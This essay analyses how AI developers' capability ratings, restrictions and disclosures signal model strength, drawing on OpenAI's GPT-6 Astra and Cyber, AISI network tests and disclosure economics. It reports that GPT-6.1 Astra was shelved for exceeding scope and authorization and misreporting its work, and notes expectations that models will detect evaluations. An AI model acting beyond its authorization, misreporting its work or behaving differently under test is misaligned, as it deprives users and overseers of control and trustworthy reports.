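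On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach that level. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The declaration itself delayed the release very little, although OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra in August to strengthen its controls.

The safeguards that allowed OpenAI to release Astra also made its rating hard to check, because they cause the model to refuse advanced cybersecurity requests. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a test of remote attacks in which Astra refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95%. An ordinary customer running the same test on Astra would have recorded a score of zero, whatever the model's underlying capability.

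AISI was in a better position. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Astra completed all 11 runs that were not cut short, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed none.

AISI had given the Astra models more access to internal systems than it intended, though no login credentials. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do once partly inside a network, not of whether they can break in. It fits OpenAI's claim that Astra was well ahead of its earlier models, but it doesn't establish that Astra meets the definition of Critical, which requires success against many real systems.

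There is more public evidence for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected customers on 5 November 2026 and also rated Critical. OpenAI says the model built working attacks for 948 of 1,724 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer saying that several generations of frontier models had already helped harden the browser.

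Mozilla benefits from early access to such models, so it is not fully impartial. But its own engineers had to put time into the repairs, and other programmers can inspect many of them. That makes this evidence easier for outsiders to check than the Linux results, which OpenAI produced with its own testing system.

### Firm ratings and precautions

OpenAI made a precautionary declaration about Astra when it had not established how dangerous the model was. Twenty-five days later, it firmly declared that the model had crossed the threshold. The table compares these two statements with other declarations.

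| Model | Date | What the developer declared | Firm or precautionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that it needed stricter safeguards against weapons misuse | Precautionary |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity | Precautionary |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Precautionary |
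| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Firm |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Firm |

Precautionary declarations are weaker evidence of capability because cautious developers with weak models may also make them. They also depend on how good the developer's tests are. Suppose two developers each have a model that is safely below a threshold, but one developer's tests can rule out the danger 90% of the time and the other's only 40%. If each makes a declaration whenever its tests can't rule out the danger, the first will do so unnecessarily in 10% of cases and the second in 60%. An outsider who ignored this difference would tend to overrate the capability of the model with the worse tests.

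A firm rating doesn't have this problem, but it puts models of different ability in the same category. GPT-6 Cyber is rated Critical in cybersecurity, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as giving GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. But on a test of finding flaws in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra 32%, according to ETV Bharat. A developer that has already declared one model Critical tells outsiders little by giving its next one the same rating.

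### When a withheld model reveals a fault

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI's concern was that the model might act against its users' wishes, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos because of what users might do with it.

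Because the previous Astra remained available, OpenAI lost only what customers would have paid for the improvement. Outsiders could not test the shelved model. They had some reason to believe OpenAI's explanation, since a company trying to impress people would be unlikely to claim falsely that its model had exceeded its instructions. But OpenAI might have preferred admitting a safety fault to admitting that an expensive new model was disappointing. Outsiders had almost no evidence that the decision was a sign of hidden capability.

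OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving its predecessor, and described it as its most capable model for complex professional work. The release makes it less likely that the company had run into a lasting technical problem. It is also some evidence of safety skill, though the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes the new model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) as mostly similar to the original Astra's. OpenAI seems to have corrected a decline in reliability without improving much on the original Astra, which it was already selling.

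### Did investors and customers respond to the restriction?

Anthropic announced the Mythos restriction on the same day as the test results. If people then thought more highly of the company, the reason could have been the restriction, the results, the $100 million in credits, or the names of the companies that joined Project Glasswing.

Comparisons with other models help a little. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the ordinary way, it reported that the model had found more than 500 serious flaws. Newport finds the wording almost identical to that of the Mythos announcement, which caused far more alarm. This suggests that restricting Mythos helped attract attention, although the thousands of flaws it found are also more alarming than 500. Nvidia's shares fell sharply after DeepSeek freely released R1, so investors can apparently react strongly to evidence of capability even when the model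 isn't restricted.

Marcus observes that Anthropic's valuation rose after the Mythos announcement, but this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because investors were also learning about Anthropic's sales and its other models during those months. The State of AI, a website about the AI industry, argues that business customers see a restriction as a sign that the company is serious about security, but it gives no data. Even if it is right, those customers may trust Anthropic more without thinking its models are better.

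A more measurable reaction followed *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed they could release them safely. Before the market opened on 24 November 2026, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too…*.

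If investors had taken the report only as evidence of hidden capability, we might have expected the shares to rise. But they could have believed the report and still sold, because a powerful model earns less if the company can never release it. The report also may not have caused the fall. The shares had been trading for less than a week, news about Nvidia had come out the day before, and two days earlier OpenAI had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Premarket trading is also usually thin, so a few orders can move prices.

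OpenAI's valuation is also hard to interpret. Reports at the end of September said it was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Bloomberg reported $1.25 trillion in mid-November. Between those reports, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, paused some of its training and postponed its public listing. Both figures also come from negotiations rather than completed sales.

### Why good developers might prove their quality

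An outsider who can check a model directly doesn't have to guess what a restriction means. Grossman's seller of apples had to label his box because buyers assumed an unlabelled one was empty. Paul Milgrom reached a similar result in *Good News and Bad News*, also published in 1981, for a seller who chooses which facts to report but cannot lie.

Milgrom also gave an exact meaning to good news. An observation x is better news than y if it leads to a higher opinion of the product whatever the buyer believed beforehand. Writing f(x | strong) for the probability of seeing x when the product is strong, this happens exactly when

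f(x | strong) / f(x | weak) > f(y | strong) / f(y | weak)

These are the same ratios that determine how much outsiders learn from a safety commitment.

Suppose five developers have unreleased models that would score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a test, and investors value each developer at its score. If all five stay silent, investors value each at the average, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 gain by revealing their scores. The remaining three average 40, so the developer with 60 reveals its score too. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 does the same. Investors then know that the last developer's model would score 20. In the table, each developer also has to pay to reveal its score.

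| Cost of revealing a score | Who reveals, starting from silence | What investors assume about the silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 60, 80 and 100 | 20 |
| 15 | 60, 80 and 100 | 30 on average |
| 25 | 80 and 100 | 40 on average |
| 45 | Nobody | 60 on average |

If revealing its score costs 25, the developer with 60 would have only 35 left, so it prefers to stay silent and be valued at 40. If the cost is 45, even the best developer stays silent. The cost may be the price of the test or the value of secrets that a rival would learn.

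Developers may also be silent because they have no results to report. Suppose five more developers have not tested their models, and investors expect these to average 60. Even if revealing a score is free, the developers that scored 20 and 40 can now stay silent. Investors cannot tell them apart from the untested developers, so they value all seven at about 51.

Limited disclosure seems to be a problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The next edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), judged that companies outside the leading group were still far behind on basic transparency. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from four leading developers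 and observed that the evidence most important to a release decision may remain inside the company.

Unravelling also requires the audience to agree on what counts as good news. Investors may welcome a high score on a test of cyberattacks, while a regulator may worry about it. A developer with a high score may therefore reasonably keep it private, and outsiders then can't distinguish it from a silent developer with a low score.

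### Evidence that is easy to check

Mathematical proofs are the best example of evidence that is easy to verify but reveals little about how a model works. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a computer can check every step of one written in a formal language such as Lean. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

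If the proof is correct, it will be very strong evidence that Anthropic has a model with exceptional mathematical ability, or at least that a mathematician and a model can do exceptional work together. Outsiders still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and learn how much the mathematician contributed. The proof would not show whether the model is safe to release or how well it does other work.

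A developer can do something similar with software flaws that it can't yet publish. It can put each report through a hash function, which turns a document into a short code that doesn't reveal the contents, and publish the codes. Once the flaws are fixed, it can release the reports, and anyone can confirm that they match the codes. This proves that the developer had the reports when it published the codes, though not that an AI model wrote them.

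OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text are much harder to verify. Its chief scientist published them on 22 November 2026 in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. The figures are log-perplexity scores, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems. If these use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

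OpenAI measured these scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. The scores also reflect only pre-training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores, although GPT-5.2 was much more capable because of what OpenAI did after pre-training.

According to Hindustan Times, no figures comparable to OpenAI's were available from other developers. Their absence does not reveal much about those developers. The essay was only days old, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI did not consider different companies' scores directly comparable. Both points weaken the unravelling argument, by which investors might suspect that the other developers had worse scores.

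### What a commitment adds after an independent test

Suppose outsiders think a developer has a 50% chance of being strong. It then makes a safety commitment that 80% of strong developers and 40% of weak ones would make, which raises their estimate to 67%. Now suppose they see a report from an independent tester before the commitment. Strong developers get a favourable report 90% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time, so a favourable report raises the estimate to 90%. The same commitment then raises it only to 95%.

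Even that assumes the commitment depends on something the tester did not measure. If developers withhold a model exactly when it does well on the same test, outsiders who have seen the result learn nothing more about its capability from the decision to withhold it. The Mythos restriction was probably close to this case, since Anthropic said it restricted the model because of the cybersecurity ability that AISI then measured.

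Outsiders could still learn things from a commitment that independent tests don't show. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed AISI's simulation every time, so their success rates cannot show which is better, though the newer model was cheaper to run, at a median of $168 per success compared with $429. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, which could make any test less reliable.

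A developer can make testing more informative by promising in advance to submit every frontier model to the same evaluator and to let the evaluator publish all the results. Without that promise, the developer may arrange tests only for its best models or publish only the results it likes. Even if every developer makes this promise, outsiders can still learn a good deal from the evaluator's reports.

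When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pre-training its next flagship model, AISI could have tested Anthropic's current models but not the next one, which didn't exist yet. AISI therefore couldn't have measured how good that model would be or how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic expected it to be.
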